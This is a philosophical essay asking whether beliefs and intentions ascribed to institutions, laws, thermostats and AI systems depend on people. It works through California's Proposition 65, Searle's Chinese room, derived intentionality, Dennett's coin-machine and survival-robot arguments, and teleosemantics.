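# Do the beliefs and intentions we ascribe to institutions, texts and computers depend on people?

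## What it means to say that a company knows or a program wants

A mental-state ascription is a statement that something believes, knows, wants, intends or understands. Most are about human beings, but people also ascribe mental states to companies and governments, laws and contracts, and machines from heating controls to chatbots. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether these nonhuman ascriptions are ever literally true. Those who think some are true disagree about what makes them true, and especially about how much their truth depends on the people who staff, write, build, use or interpret the thing.

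Proposition 65, a California law of 1986, requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals "known to the State of California to cause cancer". In *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, the philosopher Tollefsen (2025) sets this warning beside a sentence from *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report: "The FBI lacked the ability to know what it knew." Here "knew" covers information that was somewhere in the bureau, and "know" covers information that the bureau could find and use. FBI agents wrote up their interviews, but the bureau had no reports officers to condense these records into something that others could retrieve, and most of what it had on Bin Ladin was held in its New York office, one of 56 field offices.

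Lawyers say that a statute "intends" some result. Judges sometimes use a milder word. In the Ninth Circuit's *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals ruling about Proposition 65, the law has a "function", while the Environmental Protection Agency "believes" and "intends". People also say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, an example made famous by the computer scientist John McCarthy. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), and complained that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model's replies suggested he was misleading it on purpose, until a web search confirmed the date.

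### How California comes to know something

California law defines when the warning is true. Under the provision reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, a chemical is known to the state to cause cancer if the state's qualified experts think that valid testing has clearly shown that it does, if a body those experts consider authoritative has formally identified it as a cause of cancer, or if a state or federal agency has formally required it to be labeled as one. The experts sit on two committees whose members the Governor appoints, according to *Proposition 65 in Plain Language*, published by the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which administers the law. The list of known chemicals must also include substances that the state's Labor Code identifies.

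In July 2017 OEHHA listed the weedkiller glyphosate through the Labor Code, because a working group of 17 scientists at the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in March 2015. OEHHA had evaluated glyphosate in drinking water twice before, and both times found it unlikely to present a cancer hazard. So California "knew" that glyphosate causes cancer, although its own agency had judged this unlikely and the scientists behind the listing had called it only probable.

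Growers and manufacturers who did not want to print the warning went to court. The trial judge accepted that California might "know" that glyphosate causes cancer in the statute's sense, but thought that an ordinary shopper would understand the word differently, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that the wording is misleading. In ordinary English nobody can know something false, so if California knows that glyphosate causes cancer, glyphosate does cause cancer. In the statutory sense, however, the state can know this and be wrong. The phrase still heads OEHHA's *Proposition 65 List of Carcinogens or Reproductive Toxicants* (2026), dated 31 July.

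"Known to the state" may well be just a legal label that has nothing to do with knowledge, and that possibility is worth checking wherever somebody ascribes a mental state to something unusual. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 25249.6* sets out the duty to warn, which forbids a business to "knowingly and intentionally" expose anyone to a chemical "known to the state". The statutory definition covers only the state's knowledge, and courts have their own rules for a company's, so "know" may not mean the same thing in both phrases.

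### Attitudes, content and grounds

An attitude is a state such as belief, desire or intention, directed at something that a that-clause or a to-clause can express, as in the belief that the earth moves or the intention to go home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* notes that it is controversial whether "Jill wanted Jack to fall" reports a relation to a proposition, as "Jill believed that Jack fell" does, but the dispute is more about grammar and logic than about minds. Philosophers sort attitudes by how they are supposed to match the world. A belief is false if it does not fit the world, while a desire is unsatisfied until the world changes to fit it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls attitudes of the first kind cognitive and those of the second kind conative. "Thinks the room is cold" ascribes a cognitive attitude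 and "wants it warmer" a conative one, and an account that works for one may fail for the other.

The content of a state is what it is about together with what it represents as being so. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* imagines a woman, Ava, who sees the planet and believes that Hesperus is shining but does not believe that Phosphorus is, because she thinks "Phosphorus" names another planet. "Hesperus is shining" and "Phosphorus is shining" are about the same object, but only the first gives the content of her belief. So knowing which object a state is connected with is not enough to determine its content, and this causes trouble even for very simple devices.

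Intentionality is the property of being about something. The word comes from the Latin *tendere* and suggests a mind aimed at an object like a drawn bow. Intentionality has no special connection to doing things on purpose. Beliefs, fears and hopes have it as well as intentions, and so, in some way, do maps and sentences.

The ground of an ascription is the set of facts that make it true. (This is different from "symbol grounding" in AI research, which is the connection of words with perception.) A ground is easy to confuse with people's reasons for making the ascription. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024), a paper on human-robot interaction, separates the two using the example of a man called John. John's having a certain belief about a robot makes it true that he attributes a state to it, whether or not he says anything and whatever is inside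 the robot. What would make John right is a further question, and evidence about people like him does little to answer it. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) reports that participants ascribed mental states to human adults, groups and artificial agents to the same degree. This is a finding about the participants, and the paper itself grants that researchers should perhaps avoid ascribing knowledge and belief to artificial agents except as a metaphor.

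We can discuss belief and intention without first settling what consciousness is, because people have many attitudes they are not currently thinking about. A person can want for months to propose to a partner, for example, while spending most of that time thinking about other things. Some authors deny that the topics can be separated in this way. The philosopher John Searle held that mental states must be at least potentially conscious, and Tollefsen mentions critics who argue that groups cannot believe anything because they are not conscious.

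### Three ways of depending on people

If a company knows something or a program wants something, that knowledge or desire could depend on people in several ways. Arguments about machines and institutions often shift from one of these ways to another.

The weakest kind of dependence is causal, which means that the thing would not have come to be in its state without certain people. A child who learnt from a teacher that Burundi lies south of Rwanda depends on the teacher in this way, but nobody concludes that the belief is really the teacher's. Every company, statute, thermostat and chatbot exists because of people. If causal dependence alone made a state really someone else's, educated humans would have hardly any beliefs of their own.

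Constitutive dependence is stronger. It holds when a thing's being in a state consists, at least partly, in facts about certain people. California's knowledge, as the statute defines it, is a clear example. California knows once the experts have formed their opinion or an agency has ordered the label, because its knowledge consists in those opinions and orders, not in some further process they cause.

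A thing's beliefs may also depend on interpreters, the people who make sense of what it does. On the stronger view, the interpreters must be real, and a thing has beliefs only while somebody actually treats it as a believer. This is constitutive dependence again, with onlookers in place of makers or members. Interpretationism is usually milder. It holds that a system has attitudes if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them. An explanation can be good even if nobody ever gives it, so on this view a thing could have beliefs even if no one had noticed it.

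Tollefsen argues that ascriptions often bring about the behaviour they describe. For example, after a court held that a bank knew what its employees had each known only in part, banks brought in software to combine such information. The court's ascription helped to produce a state that people could later correctly ascribe to banks, but it does not follow that the state consists in anyone's ascribing it.

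Three questions help distinguish these forms of dependence in a particular case. Before asking them, one has to specify which people they concern, because the answers may differ for a thing's makers, members, users and interpreters.

1. The vanishing test: if the people vanished, would the state remain?
2. The changed-intentions test: if their intentions had differed while the thing's workings stayed the same, would its content differ?
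3. The lone-attitude test: can the thing hold an attitude that none of them holds?

A belief or other state that we ascribe to a thing probably consists in something about people if it would end when they were gone, even though the thing itself carried on working as before. A state that would outlast the people may still depend on them, because facts about their past would remain. For example, a letter may keep its meaning after its writer dies, and that meaning may still consist in what the writer meant.

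The changed-intentions test is the most direct of the three. Intentions normally affect a machine through its construction, which the test holds fixed. Any remaining difference in content cannot have come through the machine's workings, so the content's dependence on intentions must be constitutive.

The lone-attitude test can rule out that a thing's attitude is just some person's attitude under another name. It can't rule out that the attitude depends on people, though people tend to suppose it does. The California statute doesn't require any official to believe that glyphosate causes cancer, so the state can know this, in the statutory sense, even if nobody in its government believes it. But the state's knowing still consists entirely in what certain people concluded and ordered.

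### Testing a thermostat

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip made of two metals that bends as the air cools. When the temperature falls below the setting on the dial, say 20 °C, the strip closes a contact and the boiler starts. People say that the thermostat thinks the room is too cold and wants it at 20 °C.

If everyone vanished on a winter evening with gas still in the pipes, the air would cool to 19 degrees, the thermostat's strip would bend, and the boiler would start. Whether the thermostat would still have a thought depends on what we take the thought to be. If the thought was only the closed contact and its effect on the boiler, it would remain. It would also remain if it was the contact together with the purpose for which an engineer put it there, since the engineer did have that purpose. It would disappear only if the thermostat needed someone around who treats it as a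 thinker. The vanishing test therefore separates this last account from the others but doesn't help us choose among those others.

Changing the makers' intentions is more revealing. The makers wanted people in the room to be comfortable. Suppose an identical thermostat in an identical room had makers who wanted to protect a piano. "Too cold" now seems to mean too cold for the piano. If the state is described only as "the air is below 20 °C", the change of purpose makes no obvious difference, but this description leaves open which air is meant. If someone holds a candle under the strip in a freezing room, the contact stays open. The thermostat has made a mistake if its state is about the room, but not if its state is about the air around the strip. The metal behaves the same way on either description, and perhaps people are inclined to say "the room" because they know what thermostats are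 for.

One possible reply is that the boiler warms the whole room and the warmth comes back to the strip, and this loop might single out the room as what the device is about without relying on its makers' purposes. But the loop does not obviously explain what makes the room "too cold" and not just cold. It is also unclear why the loop should single out the room's air and not its walls, which also warm up.

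The remaining test is whether a thermostat can have an attitude that no person shares. It can, if it has attitudes at all. At three in the morning, when nobody in the house has any view about the temperature of the hall, the thermostat switches on the heating. If it thinks the hall is cold, it thinks something that no one else does. It can also "want" something that no one else wants. If the cat knocks the dial round to 26, the thermostat "wants" a temperature that no member of the household, and no engineer, ever wanted for that hall. But passing this test doesn't show much about a company or a chatbot, because a strip of metal can pass it even though everything it could be said to think or want lies on a scale that its makers fixed.

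### The possible answers

Somebody who denies that the thermostat thinks can still accept the way people talk about it, on the view that such ascriptions are false but useful. Tollefsen calls this view fictionalism when the subject is institutions, and says few people end up embracing it because it leaves open why the fictions should be so useful. It is easier to accept for gadgets. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Shanahan (2022) offers "My phone thinks we're in the car park" as shorthand for processes whose details nobody cares about. He argues that such talk is harmless because no one takes it seriously enough to ask a watch to get the time right next time. He thought that a simple question-answering program built on a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next word or word-part) does not "really" know that Burundi is south of Rwanda, though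 he left open that the word might apply to other systems. He used "really" in a modest sense, to ask whether people would still want to say "know" once they had learnt more about how the system works.

Another answer is that an ascription can be true of a thing in its own right, because of how the thing is organised and what it does. A company's belief would then belong to the company as a person's belongs to the person, even if the company could not exist without its staff. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues along these lines that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have both. It acknowledges that some theorists will disagree because they think a believer's inner workings must resemble a human's. The thermostat is an awkward case for this answer, since an account broad enough to count it as a believer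 may count almost anything as one.

Another answer is that the ascription is true, but only because of people's mental states. The model is words and pictures, which, on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, have content to the extent that a speaker uses them to convey the contents of her own mental states. For groups, the philosopher Anthony Quinton held in 1976 that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to all or most of its members. For machines, the best-known defender of this view is Searle, who distinguished aboutness that a thing has by itself from aboutness that people give it, and both from behaviour that merely looks as if it were about something.

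## The argument that machines borrow their meaning from people

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most readers would say he didn't eat it, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could give such answers because they stored an outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers thought that a machine running such a program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used the name "strong AI" for the general claim that a computer with the right program really has mental states and that the program explains how human minds work. He argued that the computer understands nothing.

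Searle accepted that people often talk as if machines understood things. They say that an automatic door "knows when to open" and that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature. He explained that our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally extend our own intentionality to them. He thought this was only metaphor, and that the door does not understand anything in the way he understood English. McCarthy, who thought that such ascriptions help to explain what machines do, had written that even thermostats can have beliefs. Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He admitted that he was asserting this without argument. He did argue for a claim about programs, which depends on a distinction between several ways in which a thing can seem to be about something.

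### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

Suppose a woman walks into a restaurant wanting a hamburger. Her desire is about hamburgers whether or not anyone interprets it that way. This is original intentionality, which Searle called intrinsic. The word "hamburger" on the menu is also about hamburgers, but only because English speakers use those letters for them, so its intentionality is derived. The ivy on the restaurant wall grows as if it wanted to reach the light, but it has no desires, and nobody has given it a meaning as English speakers did with the word. In later work Searle called cases like the ivy as-if intentionality.

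With computers it is easy to confuse derived intentionality with as-if intentionality. People can give a thing's symbols a meaning without giving the thing a belief. A road sign can mean that there is a bend ahead without believing it. Similarly, the "4" on a calculator's display has a derived meaning, the number four, but that doesn't make it true that the calculator thinks the answer is four.

The journal that published Searle's article printed it with 27 commentaries and his replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. In those replies he contrasted intrinsic intentionality with "observer-relative" intentionality, which exists only relative to people who use or interpret the thing. Whitmer reports in *Concluding Remarks* that this contrast caused more controversy than any other point in a discussion of his own paper on Searle.

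Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* quotes an example from Searle's later work on society, a five-dollar bill, which is a five-dollar bill only because there is a human institution of money. But a person can still be wrong about how much money is in her pocket. Similarly, if the meanings of a computer's symbols are observer-relative, it doesn't follow that statements about those meanings are false, or that each observer can make them true at will.

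### The argument in steps

Searle's argument can be put like this:

1. The symbols in a computer mean something only because people assign them a meaning.
2. Running a program on the symbols adds no meaning to them.
3. A computer, considered just as a computer, has nothing except symbols and a program.
4. So the "beliefs" we ascribe to a computer are either ours or nobody's.

Searle thought that brains are machines that think, and that people could in principle build an artefact that thinks if it had the same causal powers as a brain. In the abstract of his article, he wrote that anyone who wants to create intentionality artificially "could not succeed just by designing programs". His argument is therefore about programs, and it does not support the common idea that a thing's meaning must be borrowed because people made it.

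It is also unclear what "ours" means here. Suppose someone sets a calculator to multiply 48,317 by 2,906 and leaves the room. The display shows 140,409,202. Perhaps nobody has ever believed that this is the product of those two numbers. If so, the calculator can't have borrowed that belief from anyone. It has borrowed people's use of the digits and the multiplication sign, which together settle what the display means. On this reading, a machine's output can mean something that no person thinks, even though its meaning consists in facts about what people do. In the same way, California can know something about glyphosate that none of its officials knows.

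It is also unclear which people the meaning depends on. Searle thought that the intentionality a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which applies his distinction to language models, likewise holds that a thermometer's reading is about something only because users and designers interpret it. But if an engineer designs a thermometer to measure the air in a room and a cook puts it in soup, their intentions give the same reading different contents. And if a letter can keep its meaning after its writer dies, derived meaning must depend partly on what people did in the past, not only on what they have in mind now.

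### How freely can people assign meanings?

Even if symbols in a computer mean something only because people assign them a meaning, not every assignment makes sense of what the computer prints. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) describes a machine that prints lines of arithmetical symbols such as "= 5 = 1 ÷". On the usual reading this is nonsense, but the symbols might be in code. There are more than a trillion ways to reassign the usual meanings of the fifteen symbols among them. One code turns the line into "9 ÷ 9 = 8", which looks like arithmetic but is false. Another turns it into "1 + 1 = 2" and also turns the machine's other lines into true equations.

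Someone who has found this second code can predict what the machine will print. If a new line begins "7401", that means "9 − 6 =" in the code, so the next symbol should be the one that stands for three. Haugeland concluded that such an interpretation really connects the symbols with numbers. Although people choose to read the lines as arithmetic, they don't create the fit between the two.

But I don't think this refutes the premise, because the same symbols can fit more than one thing well. Haugeland also describes a game with 33 dominoes and two baskets that corresponds move for move to the solitaire game in which pegs jump over one another. A list of moves that fitted the pegs would fit the dominoes equally well. Something else has to determine which game the list is about, and the obvious candidate is what somebody uses the list for. So symbols may need people to use them in order to have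 meaning, even though the structure of the system does much to determine what the symbols mean.

### The Chinese room

To support the premise that running a program adds no meaning, Searle imagined running one himself. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. The rules identify characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand back when he receives others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a "story", another "questions", and the characters he hands back "answers". The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. He does everything that a computer running the program would do, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

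The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates Searle's argument as a short refutation of strong AI. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives anything running it an understanding of Chinese. Searle could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

Searle's critics at Berkeley made the systems reply, which is that he is only one part of a larger system and the whole system understands Chinese. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of characters. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still wouldn't know that any of the characters were about hamburgers. He added that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand too, since one can describe digestion as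 information processing.

The memorising answer assumes that Searle understands whatever any part of him understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose objection the encyclopedia reports, denied this, pointing out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most cricketers couldn't solve them. Another critic, David Cole, imagined somebody outside the room asking "How tall are you?" in Chinese. The answer would not be about Searle's height or express his memories or opinions. If anyone understood the conversation, it would be somebody other than Searle, so his failure to understand it is weak evidence that nobody does.

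These objections do not show that the system understands Chinese either. I think *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) is right to grant that the system's lack of understanding doesn't follow from the man's, and to hold that anyone who says a symbol-manipulating system understands must now explain how it could. It also notes that Searle conceded more to his opponents than he needed to, because the man in the room, unlike a processor, already understands English, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it.

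In the robot reply, critics at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. We know what hamburgers are partly because we have seen and eaten them, and a robot that could do something similar might connect the word to the food. Searle said these critics had conceded his point that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more characters.

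Again, what the man knows may not matter. The cells at the back of a person's brain don't know that their signals come from her eyes, but she still sees. Unlike a defender of the systems reply, a defender of the robot reply can accept that programs add no meaning and still reject the argument, by denying that people are the only possible source of meaning for a machine's symbols. If the right causal connection with hamburgers is enough for a symbol to be about them, the robot's symbols could be about hamburgers whether or not anyone interpreted them that way. Searle's example does not rule this out, because it shows only that the man would not notice the connection.

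### Does borrowed meaning have to come from people?

Haugeland, like Searle, distinguished artefacts, which have meaning only because we give it to them, from genuine understanding, which is about things in its own right. In *Intentionality*, an entry for *The Oxford Companion to the Mind*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) illustrate the idea with an encyclopedia. It contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device for people to use. If somebody put it on a computer that answered typed questions, a naive user might think there was a person at the other end, but the computer would still be a tool. Even a chess computer that has the goal of winning and hides its plans from its opponent would have that goal and those plans only by derivation. Dennett and Haugeland remark that this line of thought has persuaded many people, although it "is not really an argument".

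A related argument, however, holds that something must have a meaning it did not borrow. If all meaning were borrowed, the menu would get its meaning from the thoughts of English speakers, those thoughts would get theirs from something else, and so on without end. There would then be nothing to borrow from, just as people can't all live on loans if nobody has ever had any money.

I think the regress argument succeeds in showing that if anything has meaning, something has it originally. One objection is that meaning could be borrowed in a circle, just as people accept banknotes because other people accept them, and this works even though no one's acceptance comes first. But accepting a banknote already involves having attitudes about it, so the example assumes aboutness and can't show how a circle would produce it.

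The argument doesn't show that the original source of meaning is a human being. Even if all borrowed meaning has an original source, it needn't all have the same one. Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, describes two alternatives. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that sentences get their meaning from thoughts, but held that thoughts get theirs from symbols in the brain. Dennett, who attacked the idea of original intentionality, suggested that the source of meaning might be as far back as our genes. Searle himself thought it natural to ascribe intentionality to apes and dogs, so even on his view humans aren't the only source.

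The regress argument also doesn't show that machines can't be a source of meaning. Someone who learns the word "quark" from a textbook can go on to have thoughts about quarks that aren't in the textbook, and a machine that got its first symbols from people might in principle add meaning of its own. To rule this out, Searle needs the premises that programs add no meaning and that nothing else in a computer could add it, and the regress argument supports neither premise.

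Some authors avoid the regress by dropping the distinction between original and derived intentionality. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) holds that intentionality is the existence of a certain function relating a system's states, and nothing more, in brains as well as in computers. On this account, people have no purer form of intentionality for a language model to borrow. The paper presents this as a rival framework, not as a refutation of Searle on his own terms. That seems fair, since Searle would say that a function can exist without being about anything.

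### Two senses of "meaning"

Horst noticed that "derived" is ambiguous. In the causal sense, a thing's meaning is derived if it was caused partly by something else already having the same meaning. Meaning that is not derived in this way is intrinsic. Horst thought Searle probably had this sense in mind, but he found no argument in Searle for the claim that the meaning of mental states is never derived.

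The causal definition gives odd results. A child's belief about Burundi, learned from a teacher, counts as having derived meaning, because the teacher's belief had the same content and helped to cause the child's. The calculator's display of 140,409,202 counts as intrinsically meaningful, because nobody had that thought before. A defender could reply that the definition applies to each digit separately, and that people gave the digits their meanings, but the child's belief would still count as derived. Searle's contrast therefore can't be causal if it is meant to separate people from calculators.

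Horst proposes instead that "meaning" has different senses when applied to symbols and to thoughts. He compares it with Aristotle's example of "healthy". A healthy person is in good health, while healthy food contributes to the good health of those who eat it. The food does not contain health that it passes on. Similarly, to say that a symbol means something may be to say that people use it to express a thought, or that they have a convention for interpreting it. If so, the statement is partly about people because of how "means" is defined for symbols.

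This would be a serious problem for the computational theory of mind, which explains the meaning of thoughts by the meaning of symbols in the brain. If a symbol has meaning only in the sense that somebody interprets it, the theory explains thoughts by symbols whose meaning depends on further thoughts. Its defenders can say they are using "meaning" in a new sense, but then they have to explain what that sense is. Horst imagines someone who decides to call food healthy whenever it is full of vitamins. A meal with ten thousand times the recommended dose would be extremely healthy in this new sense, but that would not show it was good for anyone.

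Horst found only the beginnings of this objection in Searle and fellow critic Kenneth Sayre, and he developed it over several more chapters on the nature of symbols. He also rejected a cruder complaint, that computers by definition work on meaningless symbols. A computer's operations are formal in that they don't depend on what the symbols mean, but the symbols may still have meanings. A program that sorts surnames works the same way whether or not the surnames belong to anyone.

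If Horst is right, the symbols in a computer depend on people constitutively, and we can know this without a thought experiment like the Chinese room. But this doesn't show that machines have no meaning of their own. Horst mentions that a fish can be healthy in the sense that a person is, and also be healthy food once it is dead, so the two senses don't exclude each other. Similarly, a machine's symbols could have meaning for us, as words do, while the machine also had states that were about things, as thoughts are. To rule that out, one would need an account of what it takes for a state to be about something in the way a thought is, and a reason to think that machines fail to meet it.

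### Consciousness and the copied hieroglyphs

Searle moved toward the view that what the machine lacks is consciousness. By 2010 he was describing the Chinese room as a demonstration that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that the original argument was about understanding and does not directly support the claim about consciousness.

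Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, restates the case against machine meaning in a way that does not depend on whether language models are conscious. He imagines someone who copies hieroglyphs attentively, trying to get every stroke right, but has no idea what they say. The copyist is conscious and has a goal, but this does not give the copied signs any content for the copyist that could be correct or incorrect. Krzanowski argues that even if a language model were conscious, its words would not necessarily mean anything to it. He concludes that the apparent meaning of a model's output is best understood as something human readers project onto it.

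The man in the Chinese room was also conscious, so Krzanowski's example is less new than the conclusion drawn from it. The conclusion is useful because it means we can't infer that a machine understands just because it is conscious. But it leaves open whether something other than consciousness could be enough for meaning. Krzanowski also argues that language models work by "probabilistic optimization processes", which do not by themselves commit a model to the truth of anything. But the firing of nerve cells, described only as electrical activity, doesn't commit anyone to the truth of anything either, and people still have beliefs.

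## Whether being designed makes a state's content borrowed

Searle's argument was about programs, but many people think a machine's meaning must be borrowed simply because somebody designed the machine. If an engineer builds a device to do a job for us, any aim the device has seems to be ours. Dennett agreed about simple devices, but in 1987 he used two examples to argue that anyone who says this about every designed thing must also say it about human beings, because natural selection designed us.

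### The coin machine

An American drinks machine contains a device built to accept quarters and reject other objects. A quarter puts the device into a certain physical state, which we can say means "this is a quarter". A worthless metal disc sometimes puts it into the same state. We call that a mistake, but nothing in the physics makes it one, since a disc of the right size and weight affects the device just as a quarter does. According to Dennett, the device is a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-disc detector, only because the people who design, own and use it want it to detect quarters.

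Then someone ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so a standard vending machine accepts either without adjustment. But the device's state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and the device makes a mistake if it accepts a US quarter.

Both the owners and the surrounding coins have changed, so it isn't obvious which change altered the meaning. Dennett thought that if the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its state is correct the first time a quarter-balboa goes in. If the device reached Panama by accident, he thought, its first response there means nothing, although later ones may mean something once somebody sees a use for it. The coin and the mechanism are the same in both cases and only the choice differs, so on the changed-intentions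 test, the content of the device's state consists partly in facts about people's purposes.

Dennett's opponents, who included Fodor and Searle, could accept all this about vending machines, but they disagreed with him about people. Dennett imagined a planet with animals that look just like horses but belong to another species, which he called schmorses. A man called Jones, who has been taken there, sees a schmorse and has the kind of thought that a horse would normally cause in him. The opponents held that there is a fact about whether Jones has the false belief that he is seeing a horse or the true belief that he is seeing a schmorse, even if nobody could find out which. Dennett thought that we should interpret Jones by the same rules as the coin device, and that nothing settles which belief he has if those rules don't.

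Unlike the device, however, Jones was not selected for a job by anyone. Anyone who says that his thoughts have borrowed content needs to identify something that did for him what the franchise holder did for the device.

### The survival robot

Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for about four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. Somebody might decide to build a road through a fixed installation, so you build a giant robot that carries the capsule around.

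You will be asleep, so the robot has to find energy, notice danger and make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it must also compete with their robots for fuel and work out when to cooperate with them. It will set itself lesser goals, some of which may take a century. Another robot might persuade it to give up protecting you.

Anyone who thinks that designed things have only borrowed aims must say that this robot, for all its planning, has no aims of its own. Dennett then pointed out that the biologist Richard Dawkins had described human beings in much the same way, as survival machines that preserve genes. Like the robot, we can adopt goals that work against the purpose for which we exist. Dennett's argument comes to this:

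1. If something designed a thing to serve an end, the thing's aims and the contents of its states are borrowed from the designer.
2. Natural selection designed human beings, and their genes are the beneficiaries.
3. So the aims and contents of human minds are borrowed from natural selection.

Dennett held that a shopping list in someone's head gets its meaning the same way a list on paper does, from its role in a larger scheme of purposes, and that this scheme originated in natural selection. He did not conclude that our thoughts are unreal.

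The obvious objection to the second premise is that natural selection has no foresight and isn't trying to make anything. Dennett admitted this, and also that genes couldn't be more stupid. But biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood, not for making a rhythmic noise. Dennett thought nobody could defend such statements without treating natural selection as favouring designs for reasons, even though it never represents those reasons. He even saw this as an advantage, because the regress of borrowed meaning has to stop somewhere, and it could stop at a process that represents nothing.

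But if natural selection represents nothing, it is hard to see how we could have borrowed content from it, since borrowed content has to come from something that already has content. So in the usual sense, the content of our thoughts isn't derived. Dennett could use "derived" more widely, for any content whose source lies outside the thing that has it. Human thoughts may well have derived content in that sense, but it wouldn't follow that the content really belongs to something else.

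### Where a state comes from and what fixes its content

The philosophers Adams and Aizawa replied to a related essay of Dennett's, "The Myth of Original Intentionality", in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006). They found four claims that he might be arguing for:

1. Humans have no original intentionality.
2. Whatever intentionality humans have is derived.
3. The original and derived kinds are not really distinct.
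4. Nothing at all has original intentionality.

They argue that Dennett's discussion establishes none of these claims for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to hold together. For instance, if there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality, saying that humans have only the derived sort can't be informative. The robot argument, if it worked, would support the first two claims but leave the others open, since natural selection might itself be an original source of intentionality.

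Adams and Aizawa allow that people may have some innate representations and innate knowledge, but say that these are not representations for the genes, because the genes don't use them. This distinguishes a person from an encyclopedia, which has readers. They also don't insist that language gets its content from thoughts. If it turned out not to, they point out, language would have underived content, and Dennett would still be wrong to say that there is none.

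The first premise of the robot argument doesn't distinguish causal from constitutive dependence. Suppose a surgeon restores a woman's sight, and a week later she sees a heron on a pond and believes that it is there. She wouldn't have this belief without the surgeon, but his purposes don't make it a belief about a heron. It would have the same content if he had operated only to win a bet. A designer may be related to a thing's states in the same way. The fact that something designed us therefore explains how we came to have thoughts, but it takes a further argument to show that it also fixes what they are about. Dennett had such an argument for the coin device, because he could change people's purposes there while keeping everything else the same.

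We can also suppose that the robot's builder had wanted to preserve a painting, that the capsule contains the painting, and that the robot's workings are otherwise identical. Its final aim now seems to be to keep a painting safe, not a person. But when it stops at a river, measures the depth and turns upstream toward a bridge, the state that guides it seems to be about the river in either case. So perhaps the robot would borrow its final aim from its builder without borrowing everything it could be said to believe.

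This assumes that something other than the builder's purposes can make a state about a river. In *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary (2010) objects that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of what that is. He was replying to their claim, first made in 2001, that cognition requires representations with underived content. He says they have also conceded that derived and underived representations can have the same content and differ only in how they get it. Someone can think silently, in English, that the Harbour Bridge looks beautiful this morning, and then say so aloud. If English sentences have derived content, and derived content can't be part of thinking, then the silent thought wasn't a thought. Menary also mentions mental arithmetic. A person who multiplies 347 by 957 in her head uses number symbols and a procedure she learned from other people, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene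 treats such symbols as part of how people think about numbers.

If Menary is right, we can't show that a machine doesn't think just by showing that its states have borrowed content. His argument doesn't show that the machine does think either, because a sign doesn't think even though the sentence on it can have the same content as somebody's thought. Adams and Aizawa might answer that how a state gets its content matters even when the content is the same, but then they need the theory he asks them for.

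### Content from biological functions

Teleosemantics is one family of such theories. It explains a state's content by the function of the state or of the system that uses it. Ruth Millikan developed the approach in the 1980s, and David Papineau and Karen Neander elaborated it. The function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which is why there are hearts today. Hearts also make a noise, but that isn't why natural selection favoured them.

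Frogs snap at flies, but they will also swallow a lead pellet tossed past them. Suppose a signal in the frog's brain triggers the snapping. Earlier signals of this type were useful because they led frogs to food, so the signal's function is to guide the frog to food. When a pellet triggers it, the signal misrepresents. This is an error whether or not anyone wanted frogs to catch flies, so the theory, unlike the coin device, provides a standard of correctness that doesn't come from people.

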